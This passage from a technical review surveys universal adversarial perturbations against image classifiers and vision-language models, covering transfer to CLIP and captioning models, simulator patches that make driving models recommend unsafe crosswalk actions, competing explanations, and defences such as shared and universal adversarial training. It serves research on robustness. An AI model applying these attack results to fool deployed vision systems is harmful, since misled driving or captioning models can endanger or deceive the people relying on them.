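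This pattern was even more effective on most other datasets than on ImageNet. Averaged over eight datasets, it removed 75.6% of the accuracy of encoders not used to compute it. Much of this effect came from having many encoders available during the optimisation. A pattern computed on one encoder removed 48.4%, compared with 69.2% when 16 were available and 75.6% when 64 were. Patterns computed on convolutional encoders worked poorly on transformer encoders, but patterns computed on transformers worked better on convolutional encoders, as Benz and colleagues also found. Even a pattern computed with an earlier method on GoogLeNet, an ordinary classifier, removed 42% of the CLIP encoders' accuracy on average.

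The pattern also disrupts models that generate text about an image. On photographs from the MS-COCO collection, BLIP2's score on a standard measure of caption quality fell by 64%, OpenFlamingo's by 53%, LLaVA's by 30% and MiniGPT-4's by 29%. The pattern was not designed to disrupt text generation, but these models use CLIP-type image encoders. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attacks the text as well, by combining a universal image pattern with a fixed replacement word.

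The CLIP patterns also show signs of the training data. Many look to people like buildings with scraps of lettering, although the encoders match them to unrelated things, such as cheese. Patterns from encoders trained on satellite pictures instead resemble satellite pictures, a difference that architecture alone would not explain.

Work on captioning and driving models has mostly used visible patches, which are universal but not small in the sense of the original definition. Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, altered 7 of the 577 patches into which the captioning model BLIP divides an image, with no limit on how much each patch could change. This made the model produce a chosen caption on 94% to 96% of images. Parekh used 20 photographs to compute each perturbation and 50 from another collection to test it. The attack needs full access to the model, and the study does not test whether it works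 on other models.

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) tested patches on a bus shelter and a billboard in a driving simulator. At a crosswalk, patches optimised for one of three driving models made that model recommend the unsafe action 72% to 84% of the time, and made the other models do so 58% to 72% of the time. A single patch optimised for all three succeeded 64% to 70% of the time. These rates are high across models, but they come from two road scenes, so they are weak evidence of whether a patch would work in varied surroundings.

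Fernandez and colleagues attribute 77% to 82% of the vulnerability to the image encoders and argue that patches transfer better between models with similar encoders. The crosswalk results are mixed. The patch for LeapVAD succeeded more often on OmniDrive (72%) than on Dolphins (65%), although the researchers consider LeapVAD's encoder more similar to that of Dolphins.

None of these studies of image-and-text models reports how curved the decision boundaries are or how well gradients align across images. None compares how much the pattern and the photograph each influence the output, as Zhang and colleagues did for classifiers. Testing how CLIP responds to a pattern alone is only a first step towards that comparison. The older methods should carry over at least to CLIP, because a CLIP encoder with a fixed list of class descriptions is an ordinary classifier with logits and decision boundaries.

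## Do universal and per-image perturbations have the same explanation?

Several explanations exist for why a classifier misreads an image after a small change computed for that image. None implies that one small change should work on most images, unless those images also share the weakness it exploits. Experiments comparing the two kinds of perturbation suggest that both use non-robust features, but that universal perturbations use a much narrower range of them.

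### Why one does not follow from the other

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note in their review that a small change can fool a network on virtually every image it classifies correctly, but the change can be different for each image. Universality is a stronger claim because it requires a single change, fixed in advance, that works on most images.

A hypothetical classifier shows that small per-image perturbations can exist without a small universal one. Suppose images have 10,000 dimensions, and each image has one flat boundary at distance 1, with its normal pointing in a random direction. A step of length 1 along an image's normal fools the classifier on that image. A fixed vector of length L fools it only on images where the vector's component along the normal is at least 1. Across images, these components follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation L/√10,000, or L/100.

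| Length of the fixed vector | Standard deviation of its component | Share of images fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | fewer than one in 10²³ |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 100 | 1 | 16% |
| 200 | 2 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 46% |

With one boundary per image, the share of misread images never exceeds one half, because the vector points away from the boundary for the other half. Giving each image ten boundaries in unrelated directions would raise the share to 82% at length 100, but it would still be practically zero at length 10. So if the vector is short, having many nearby boundaries cannot make up for a lack of shared directions.

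CaffeNet's universal perturbation is short in this sense. It is 15 to 40 times as long as the typical distance to the boundary, but √d is 388. If the boundary normals pointed in random directions, the perturbation's component along them would have a standard deviation of at most about 0.1 times that distance. This corresponds to the first row of the table, yet the perturbation fooled the network on 85% of images.

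### Local linearity

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. If a score w·x has n input values and each may change by at most ε, the perturbation that increases the score most is ε·sign(w). It raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, which increases the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight.

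This increase grows with the number of input values, although no value changes by more than ε. In a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, changing every value by one step out of 255 has the same effect as changing one value of average weight by 150,528 steps. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical effect is only about 388 steps when the weights are similar in size.

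In a linear classifier, the weight vector w is the same for every image, so the explanation for per-image perturbations nearly implies that universal ones exist. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. The error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They used the same pattern, sign(w), for every image, but added it to images of one digit and subtracted it from images of the other. Adding it to every image would have fooled the classifier on only about half of them.

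In a deep network, the gradient at each image takes the place of w, and it can differ between images. Local linearity therefore explains a universal perturbation only if the gradients at different images also align. In the experiments with singular vectors, the gradients aligned to some extent. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a single pattern usually cannot align with the weight vectors of all the classes. A universal perturbation does not need to, because it only has to raise one class above the others.

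*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity. It found that an image and its perturbed version lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that there are more creases between pieces in the direction of the FGSM attack than in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The findings rule out exact linearity, but a function with many slight creases can still be close to a straight line over the length of a perturbation.

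### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that linearity is not enough to explain adversarial examples, because linear classifiers are not vulnerable on some classes of images. They assume that natural images lie near a thin sheet in the space of all images. The classifier's boundary only has to separate the classes on this sheet, so it can cross the sheet at a shallow angle and pass very close to the images while still separating them all correctly.

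For example, suppose one class has a = 1, the other has a = −1, and both have b = 0. A classifier that uses the sign of a has its boundary at distance 1 from every image. A classifier that uses the sign of a + 20b makes the same predictions on these images, but a step of just over 0.05 along b is enough to change them. Tanay and Griffin found that weak regularisation, which lets a classifier fit its training data too closely, tilts the boundary in this way. Strong regularisation brings a linear classifier closer to one that picks the class with the nearer average image.

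*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) explains that the boundary tilts along directions in which the data vary little. This account comes closer to explaining universality than local linearity does, because low variance is a property of the whole dataset. In the example, the same step along b fools the classifier on every image of the first class. But if the sheet is curved, the directions that leave it change from image to image, and a single step may not work for all of them. Universality therefore requires a low-variance direction that many images share, with the boundaries near most of them tilted the same way. Fawzi and colleagues found part of this in LeNet, where CIFAR-10 images varied little along the shared directions.

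### Concentration in high dimensions

Another explanation depends on geometry rather than on how networks learn. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all points are close to any set that is large enough. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) gives the formal version. For sets A that contain at least half of the probability, it defines

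α(ε) = the largest possible share of points further than ε from A.

For points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, α(ε) falls exponentially as ε grows. If A is the set of points that a classifier gets wrong, most other points must be close to a misclassified point. The same reasoning applies to smaller error sets, but the distances are larger. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) explains that concentration limits how robust any classifier can be on a given problem.

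*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford et al., 2019) connects this idea to random noise. Suppose the classifier's decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance t, and we add noise with standard deviation σ to each input value. If the classifier misreads 1% of the noisy copies, t must be about 2.33σ. In a photograph of the usual size, the noise has a length of about 388σ, so even this low error rate implies that a change about 167 times shorter than the noise can fool the classifier. In two examples, Ford and colleagues found errors at distances of 0.159 and 0.189, where the flat-boundary model predicted 0.081 and 0.246.

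These results give a distance to the nearest error but no direction. If the error set is half of a sphere, every point can reach it by moving towards the same pole, so a universal perturbation exists. If the errors instead fill many small, scattered pieces with the same total volume, most points are at least as close to an error, but the shortest routes can have unrelated directions. Concentration applies to both cases, but it explains universality only if the error set has a simple enough shape or the data fill their regions, as the theorem by Dohmatob and colleagues assumes and real photographs do not.

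### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. In a problem with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if it still helps after the worst allowed change to each image:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

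A useful feature that fails the second condition for every γ is called non-robust. Ordinary training selects features only for their usefulness, so a classifier will rely on non-robust features whenever they improve its predictions.

The minimum in the second condition is inside the average, so the worst δ can differ for every image, but a universal perturbation must use the same δ for all of them. A feature can therefore be non-robust without being vulnerable to any fixed pattern. For example, if a feature responds to faint lines that continue an object's outline, the change that triggers it depends on where the outline is. A feature that responds to a texture anywhere in the image is more vulnerable to a fixed pattern, because the same textured pattern can trigger it on most photographs. To explain universal perturbations, the feature account needs features of this texture-like kind, with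 effects strong enough to change the prediction on most images.

### One method, two kinds of pattern

Park and colleagues compared the two kinds of perturbation using a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-M10, a dataset that groups 60 ImageNet classes into ten broad ones such as "bird", "boat" and "fungus". They made every perturbation with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the perturbation to push the classifier towards a chosen target class, then brings it back within the size limit. The method differed only in that a per-image perturbation had to work on one image and a universal one on many. The main size limit was an ℓ2 length of 6 for pixel values between 0 and 1, or 1,530 on the scale from 0 to 255.

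The recognisable parts of a universal perturbation, such as birds' heads, are also its most effective parts. The researchers tested this by cutting 64 random patches from each perturbation, each 80 by 80 pixels (about 13% of the usual image area), and testing each patch alone. They rescaled the patches from the ℓ2 perturbations to equal length so that no patch would be more effective just because it was stronger. They judged by eye how recognisable each patch was. They could not identify any meaningful regions in the per-image perturbations.

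The less recognisable patches still contributed. In the perturbations with an ℓ∞ limit, blanking them out lowered the success rate, and so did replacing them with copies of the best patches.

The researchers then shifted the perturbations relative to the images. When shifted by more than eight pixels, per-image perturbations aimed at "bird" succeeded about 10% of the time, which is chance level. Universal perturbations kept part of their effect after much larger shifts.

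Park and colleagues show that a universal perturbation should still work when shifted if the network tolerates shifts. Let T shift an image, and let δ be a universal perturbation. Since δ works on most images, it should also work on the shifted image T(x), meaning the network misclassifies T(x) + δ. Shifting this input back gives x + T⁻¹(δ), the original image with a shifted perturbation. If the network gives the same answer before and after the shift, the shifted perturbation must work too. The experiment therefore confirms a consequence of universality, but it is not separate evidence that the perturbation contains features of a bird.

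In an experiment by Crawford and colleagues that moved the image and perturbation together, standard per-image perturbations on CIFAR-10 usually remained effective after small shifts and rotations. The dataset and size limit differed from those behind the per-image result above, but the two results suggest that a per-image perturbation can be moved without losing its effect as long as it stays aligned with its own image. Its effect must depend on specific details of that image, which fits the earlier finding that the perturbation's logits alone are weak predictors of the perturbed image's logits.

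Shifts also complicate comparisons between universal perturbations, because a finely textured pattern and a copy of it moved by a few pixels can be almost perpendicular as vectors, even though they contain the same shapes. Park and colleagues found that perturbations for the same target looked alike when the optimisation started from different points. Adding a penalty meant to make the perturbations more varied mostly moved the same shapes to different places. They therefore doubt that small inner products, like those between the five GoogLeNet patterns from 2016, show that the patterns are really different.

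### What can a new network learn from them?

In their relabelling experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network only on perturbed images labelled with the perturbation's target class, then tested it on ordinary images.

In one version, the target class is random, so the visible content of the image is almost unrelated to its label. In a stricter version, each class always gets the label of the next class in a fixed order. A network that learned from the visible content would label ordinary images with the next class and get nearly all of them wrong. A network can do well on ordinary images only by learning from the perturbations.

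The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with universal perturbations, and Crawford and colleagues replicated the original experiment. Restricted ImageNet and ImageNet-M10 each have a few broad classes.

| Study and dataset | Per-image, random target | Per-image, next class | Universal, random target | Universal, next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
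| Ilyas, CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 43.7% | – | – |
| Ilyas, Restricted ImageNet | 87.9% | 64.4% | – | – |
| Crawford, CIFAR-10 | 62.0% | 33.4% | – | – |
| Park, ImageNet-M10 (ℓ2) | 74.5% | – | 23.2% | – |
| Park, ImageNet-M10 (ℓ∞) | 78.7% | – | 26.5% | 19.1% |
| Park, CIFAR-10 (ℓ2) | 64.3% | – | 23.3% | – |

The new network learns much less from universal perturbations than from per-image ones in all three of Park and colleagues' comparisons. For comparison, a ResNet-18 with random internal features can reach more than 30% accuracy on the same task after ordinary training of only its last layer.

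Park and colleagues also varied K, the number of images on which each perturbation had to work.

| K | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

The decline is not smooth. Accuracy drops when a second image is added, stays roughly level up to eight, and then falls steeply.

The first drop must occur because requiring a perturbation to work on two images changes what it contains. The images also have to share the size limit, which leaves each with only half of the perturbation, but this doesn't seem to cause the drop. Per-image perturbations with half the usual length gave an accuracy of 76.6%, slightly higher than at full length. Making the images more similar helped little. Accuracy was 23.9% when all the images used to make a perturbation came from one broad class and 27.1% when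 they came from a single original ImageNet class.

### Why does the more recognisable pattern teach less?

People can see a bird in a universal perturbation for "bird", but the results for different values of K suggest that recognisability is largely separate from usefulness for training. Accuracy had already fallen to 34.3% at K = 16, while clearly recognisable shapes appeared only from about K = 64. The shapes therefore cannot have caused most of the drop in accuracy.

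A more likely reason, suggested earlier, is that universal perturbations use a narrower range of cues. A per-image perturbation can strengthen any faint evidence for "bird" in its photograph, but a universal one needs cues that work in almost any image, perhaps a beak or the outline of a head. A person can recognise a bird from one clear example, whereas a classifier has to recognise birds in which that cue is missing or looks different.

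The gap could also come from the training set. Computing a separate universal perturbation for every image would have taken a lot of computation, so Park and colleagues used the same one for a whole batch. The new network was trained on each pattern many times and could have learned to recognise the pattern, much like a watermark, without learning anything about birds. Increasing the number of distinct perturbations raised accuracy only marginally. That makes a shortage of patterns a less likely explanation, but universal perturbations for the same target look so similar that adding more may not add much variety. Patterns aimed at individual bird species were visibly more diverse, but they required a network trained to distinguish the species.

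Universal perturbations also fail on some images. The researchers left those images out and reduced the per-image training set to match, so the number of examples does not explain the difference in accuracy.

Another possible confound is leakage of robust features. A small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can shift it slightly towards the target class, and a new network might learn from that shift. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the original experiment.

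For universal perturbations, Park and colleagues tested for leakage by training only a last layer on fixed features from other networks. Accuracy was 22.3% with features from a robust network, 26.4% with features from an ordinary VGG-16, and 35.0% with features from an ordinary ResNet-18 trained from a different starting point. Leakage could explain a good part of the little that the new network learned, but it cannot easily explain all of it, because accuracy was still 19.1% in the stricter version, where robust features point to the wrong class.

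A separate test provides better evidence that universal perturbations mostly use non-robust features. Strengthening a universal perturbation increased its success against an ordinary network but had no effect on a robust one, even though the shapes in it became easier to see. People can evidently recognise some non-robust features, such as a faint bird's head.

All these perturbations were targeted. Park and colleagues suggest that untargeted ones may behave similarly because they tend to push most images into one class. That is plausible for perturbations with a strongly dominant class but less certain for the others, which would give a new network no obvious label to learn.

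### Which kind transfers better?

If different networks learn the same non-robust features, a perturbation that uses them should transfer from one network to another. Ilyas and colleagues found support for this by training five architectures on images perturbed for a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images.

Park and colleagues' universal perturbations transferred to other networks less well than per-image ones, so by this measure, too, universal perturbations contain fewer shared features. The comparison counted only perturbed images that had fooled the original network, so the universal perturbations' lower success rate on that network does not explain the difference.

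Yet *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) says that universal perturbations have been observed to transfer better than per-image ones, across both models and datasets. The two statements may differ because one concerns targeted attacks and the other untargeted attacks. Park and colleagues required the second network to choose the target class, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds if the prediction changes at all. The "sea lion" patterns of Zhang and colleagues, for example, changed many predictions on most other networks but almost never to "sea lion". A universal perturbation may therefore disrupt many networks but produce its target class mainly on the network it was made for. A direct test would measure targeted and untargeted success for both universal and per-image perturbations at the same size limit.

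### Perturbations that contain no useful features

Not every perturbation uses features of the data. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made targeted per-image perturbations to fool one CIFAR-10 network but not a group of similar networks. These perturbations succeeded on the attacked network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard perturbations.

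A new network also learned nothing useful from these perturbations. In the stricter version of the relabelling experiment, it classified 2.5% of ordinary images correctly and gave 75.9% the label of the next class, so it had learned from the visible content. Nakkiran calls such perturbations bugs, meaning flaws in one trained classifier that reflect no pattern in the data.

An artificial task in the same article shows how training can create flaws of this kind. Each image is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a ResNet-18 trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the flaw came from fitting the wrong labels.

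Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial perturbations come from useful features. They also pointed out that the new perturbations did not transfer to other networks and that a network trained on them learned nothing from them, which strengthens the link between transferring and being learnable.

Universal perturbations don't fit clearly into this division. They transfer less than standard per-image perturbations, and models learn less from them, which makes them look more like bugs. But Crawford and colleagues found that bugs lie at sharp minima of the loss, where slight changes to the input make them fail. A universal perturbation works on thousands of different photographs and after large shifts, so it cannot depend on a sharp minimum.

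Bugs also become rare at the sizes typical of universal perturbations. With an ℓ∞ limit of one step out of 255, about 64% of successful per-image perturbations had little effect on separately trained copies of the network, but with a limit of eight steps, only 0.2% did. These figures are for per-image perturbations on CIFAR-10, so they are not direct evidence about universal perturbations. Even a universal perturbation that is specific to one network might not be a bug in this sense, because the network could be using a real feature of the data in an unusual way.

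### Can superposition explain both?

Recent explanations attribute per-image perturbations to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* tested this with a small model that had to store 100 features in 20 hidden units. The model became more vulnerable to these perturbations as it stored more features in those units.

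The paper lists six facts about adversarial perturbations that superposition could explain, including their transfer between networks, the relabelling results and their resemblance to unstructured noise. Universality is not on the list. The description of perturbations as noise fits per-image perturbations better than the universal ones in which Park and colleagues saw birds and cats. Superposition could still produce recognisable patterns if the overlapping features belong to classes that look alike, but then it no longer predicts noise.

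A simple model comes closer to explaining universality. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a retitled version of a paper discussed earlier, trained a network with two linear layers and too few hidden units to keep its classes apart. Let W be the matrix that turns an input into hidden values, and let w_j and w_k be the weight vectors that turn those values into the logits of classes j and k. For a given ℓ2 length, the perturbation that most increases the logit of k relative to that of j is proportional to

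Wᵀ(w_k − w_j).

The image does not appear in this formula, so the best perturbation is the same for every image of class j. The main text does not discuss universal perturbations, but the model implies that they exist at least for each pair of classes. They exist because the model is linear, and a linear network without superposition would also have one best perturbation per pair. Superposition affects which inputs the perturbation changes and how large it has to be.

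In a deeper network, the overlap between classes is still the same for all images, but the pixel changes needed to exploit it can differ from image to image. In vision transformers, Stevinson and colleagues used only the last layer's weights to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the remaining classes. They compared these predictions with the effects of actual per-image perturbations, estimated from the gradients at each image. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 when the network had to represent its ten classes in two dimensions, and 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

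Perturbations for different images can therefore have similar effects on the logits, especially when the classes overlap heavily. Superposition can explain universality only if similar pixel changes also produce those effects on most images. One could test this by comparing the gradients of the same class's logit across many images, in networks with more and less overlap.

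## Do universal perturbations disappear when their supposed cause is removed?

If one of these explanations is right, removing the supposed cause should also remove universal perturbations. Several groups have changed how they train networks, and some of these networks are much harder to fool with a single pattern. But nearly every method changes several suspected causes at once, so its success doesn't show which of them mattered. The most informative result is that some networks resist universal perturbations even though perturbations made for a single image still fool them almost every time.

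### What each explanation predicts

If shared curvature is the cause, flattening the boundary in the shared directions should weaken universal perturbations, even if the boundary stays as close to the images as before.

If alignment is the cause, two remedies are possible. Shrinking the gradients relative to the gaps between logits moves the boundary away from the images, which should protect against both per-image and universal perturbations. Making the gradients of different images point in unrelated directions should protect only against universal perturbations, because every image would still have a boundary nearby.

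The feature account makes a less clear-cut prediction. A network that has learned different features should be vulnerable to different patterns, but it becomes safer only if no faint, fixed pattern can imitate the new features.

### Training on ten fixed patterns

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the first such test in their 2016 paper. They computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F, with the usual ℓ∞ limit of 10, and trained the network for five more passes through the data. Each training image had a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten perturbations, scaled to the smallest length that fooled the network on that image. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, compared with 93.7% before retraining. The error rate on clean images rose slightly.

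A shared subspace with many dimensions would explain why so much of the vulnerability remained. Ten patterns span at most ten dimensions, so if the subspace has 100 and the network becomes insensitive to those ten, a new search can still find a pattern in the other 90. For a disk of radius 50, shrinking the subspace from 100 dimensions to 90 raises the curvature theorem's guaranteed length of a universal perturbation by only about 4%.

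However, if each round of training permanently removed ten dimensions, repeated rounds should gradually eliminate the subspace. After a second round with ten new patterns, the fooling rate was 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%. The subspace may be much larger than 100 dimensions, or training may create new vulnerable directions as it removes old ones. The network could also have become vulnerable to earlier patterns again, since each round used only new ones.

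Forgetting earlier patterns is probably not the main problem. A defence by Perolat and colleagues keeps every pattern computed so far, but on CIFAR-10 it gave less protection than ordinary adversarial training at the same clean accuracy (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018, *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*). Ordinary adversarial training recomputes a perturbation for each image at every step, and Mummadi and colleagues suspect that networks trained on fixed patterns overfit to them. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues also find the small benefit unsurprising, because a fixed pattern does not adapt as the network changes. If they are right, the 76.2% reflects a weak training method as much as the size of any shared subspace.

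### Patterns that change with the network

Computing a new universal perturbation at every training step would be too slow. Mummadi and colleagues instead divide each batch into groups of images and compute one perturbation per group, a method they call shared adversarial training. When each group contains a single image, the method is the same as ordinary adversarial training.

Ordinary adversarial training should help too, because the worst per-image perturbations within a given size limit cause at least as much loss as the worst universal one. An attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each image can also choose the same one every time. A network that resists all per-image perturbations of a given size therefore resists all universal ones of that size. The loss from shared perturbations lies between the per-image and universal losses.

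The table shows some of their results. Its last column gives the smallest ℓ∞ size at which they found a universal perturbation that made the network misclassify 75% of images.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | ordinary | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| | shared, groups of 64 | 93.4% | 22.7 |
| | per-image | 91.6% | 31.6 |
| | shared, groups of 64 | 91.6% | 38.1 |
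| | shared, groups of 64 | 89.9% | 44.1 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, wide ResNet-50 | ordinary | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| | shared, groups of 32 | 77.4% | 14.9 |
| | per-image | 74.8% | 20.2 |
| | shared, groups of 32 | 75.2% | 19.7 |
| | per-image | 71.8% | 23.9 |
| | shared, groups of 32 | 72.7% | 25.6 |

Shared training can increase the required perturbation size by more than half without reducing clean accuracy, or roughly triple it while lowering clean accuracy by three to five percentage points. But on ImageNet, per-image training did almost as well at similar accuracy, so much of the protection seems to come from general robustness rather than anything specific to universal perturbations.

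These sizes are upper limits, because a better attack might find a smaller pattern. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the stronger attack from 2025, argue that earlier methods underperformed because they optimised each pattern against a single fixed version of a network. Older defences may therefore look stronger than they are.

### Networks that only per-image perturbations fool

Shafahi and colleagues' universal adversarial training keeps a single perturbation throughout training and alternates between updating it and updating the network's weights. The next table gives the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 WideResNets, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8 on the universal perturbations. FGSM and PGD are attacks computed separately for each image, FGSM in one step and PGD in several. The brackets in the last two rows give the rule used to update the universal perturbation.

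| Training | Clean images | With universal perturbation | With per-image perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | – |
| Per-image, FGSM | 91.4% | 51.0% | – |
| Per-image, PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% | – |
| Universal (ADAM) | 94.3% | 91.6% | 2.6% |
| Universal (FGSM) | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

Although a universal perturbation lowered the accuracy of the network trained with the ADAM rule by less than three percentage points, a per-image attack reduced it to only 2.6%. Nearly every image must still have been close to a decision boundary, but the researchers found no single perturbation that pushed many of them across.

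We would expect this result if training had made the gradients of different images point in less similar directions, if the boundaries no longer curved around the images in the same directions, or if the network no longer responded to a fixed pattern of texture. The result supports the claim these explanations share, that universal perturbations need something images have in common as well as nearby boundaries. Shafahi and colleagues did not measure gradient alignment or boundary curvature, so their experiment can't distinguish between the explanations.

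The network may also have retained shared directions that only work beyond the limit of 8. Mummadi and colleagues question whether a perturbation updated once per step can keep up with the changing network, but the failure of the final attack suggests that it kept up reasonably well in this case.

The improvement came with little loss of accuracy on clean images in CIFAR-10, which weakens the claim that suppressing vulnerable directions must make a network less accurate. The loss was larger on ImageNet. With an ℓ∞ limit of 10, AlexNet's accuracy under a universal perturbation rose from 3.9% to 42.0%, while its clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. A ResNet-101's accuracy under attack rose from 7.2% to 74.4%.

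Mummadi and colleagues saw a similar separation in a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They trained it against either per-image perturbations or shared (universal) ones, and compared versions with about the same performance on clean images. Each method protected best against the kind of perturbation it was designed for. For a targeted attack to succeed, per-image perturbations needed a size of 11 after per-image training and 5.9 after shared training. Universal perturbations needed a size of 62.5 after per-image training and 111.7 after shared training, compared with 19.9 for the undefended network.

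Their explanation is that a per-image perturbation can both add features of the target scene and erase details of the original, such as the edge of a windowsill. A universal perturbation is the same for every image, so it can't erase details whose positions vary and has to add stronger features of the target. Training on universal perturbations would mainly teach the network to ignore added features. This fits the feature account well, but the two versions were also trained with different size limits, 8 for per-image perturbations and 30 for universal ones, which could explain some of the difference.

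*Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that a universal perturbation affects some classes more than others, so training on it leaves the network's robustness uneven across classes. Using a separate perturbation for each class improved both clean accuracy and robustness to universal attacks. A single perturbation evidently doesn't cover all the directions in which the network is vulnerable, even when it changes during training.

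### Penalising steep gradients

A training penalty can target one suspected cause more directly than adversarial training, which targets robustness as a whole. Co, Martinez Rego and Lupu (2021), in *Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, penalised the size of the network's Jacobian, its matrix of slopes. They proved upper bounds on the effect of a universal perturbation in terms of the Jacobians at the data. In their experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the penalty made networks up to four times more robust while maintaining performance on unperturbed images.

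This supports the idea that steep gradients contribute, but it doesn't test whether alignment does. Suppose two images have gradients of length 1. For a perturbation of length 1, the sum of the squared changes in their scores is at most 2 if the gradients are parallel and at most 1 if they are perpendicular. Halving both gradients lowers the maximum in the parallel case from 2 to 0.5 without changing the angle between them. A penalty on each image's Jacobian can therefore weaken universal perturbations without making the gradients any less aligned.

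Shrinking gradients does not guarantee robustness, either. Dividing all of a network's logits by ten makes every gradient ten times smaller but leaves the decision boundaries and predictions unchanged. The penalty helps only if it shrinks the gradients by a larger factor than the gaps between the logits, which moves the boundary further from the images. If the penalty does help, that is evidence about the margin as much as about the gradients.

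*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) justifies a Jacobian penalty partly by the theory that positively curved boundaries make universal perturbations effective, so the same intervention could count as support for either geometric account.

### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, proposed a penalty called CURE. Let ℓ be the training loss as a function of the image x. CURE adds a multiple of

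‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

to the loss, where z is a vector of length 1 built from the signs of the gradient, and h sets the length of the step. The penalty is small if the gradient barely changes along this step, meaning that the loss is nearly linear there.

The table gives the accuracy of networks on CIFAR-10 under per-image attack, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8.

| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
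|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The study did not test universal perturbations, but a universal perturbation cannot lower accuracy more than the strongest per-image attack of the same size. If the study's per-image attack was close to the strongest possible, no universal perturbation of that size could reduce the CURE WideResNet's accuracy much below 41%. Per-image attacks with more steps lowered it only to 41.1%. The ordinary WideResNet in the experiment by Shafahi and colleagues fell to 9.2% under a universal perturbation. CURE therefore almost certainly weakens universal perturbations.

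It is unclear whether CURE works by flattening the boundary in the shared directions. CURE penalises changes in slope along each image's gradient, which points roughly towards the boundary, but the curvature theorem concerns sideways directions that many images share. Overall curvature also fell during CURE training, so the sideways directions probably became flatter too, but the researchers did not examine the shared ones separately.

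Their own theory also shows how hard it is to separate curvature from gradient size. Let c be the increase in loss needed to change the prediction, g the gradient at the image and ν the largest curvature of the loss. If the loss is quadratic, the shortest per-image perturbation has a length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

With c = 1, a gradient of length 1 and almost no curvature, this gives a length of about 1. Raising the curvature to 4 reduces the length to 0.5, and so does doubling the gradient without adding curvature. A longer distance to the boundary could therefore result from a smaller gradient or lower curvature.

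### Changing what the network learns

Another test keeps the architecture the same and changes the training images. In *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019) used several versions of ResNet50, one trained on ImageNet, one on Stylized-ImageNet and one on both. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures in each photograph with unrelated ones but keeps the overall shapes, so a network trained on it has to rely more on shape. If universal perturbations exploit texture, they should be weaker against such a network.

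The table gives the share of ImageNet validation images that each network misclassified, with an ℓ∞ limit of 10. The patterns were optimised on these same images, so the rates for new images might be slightly lower.

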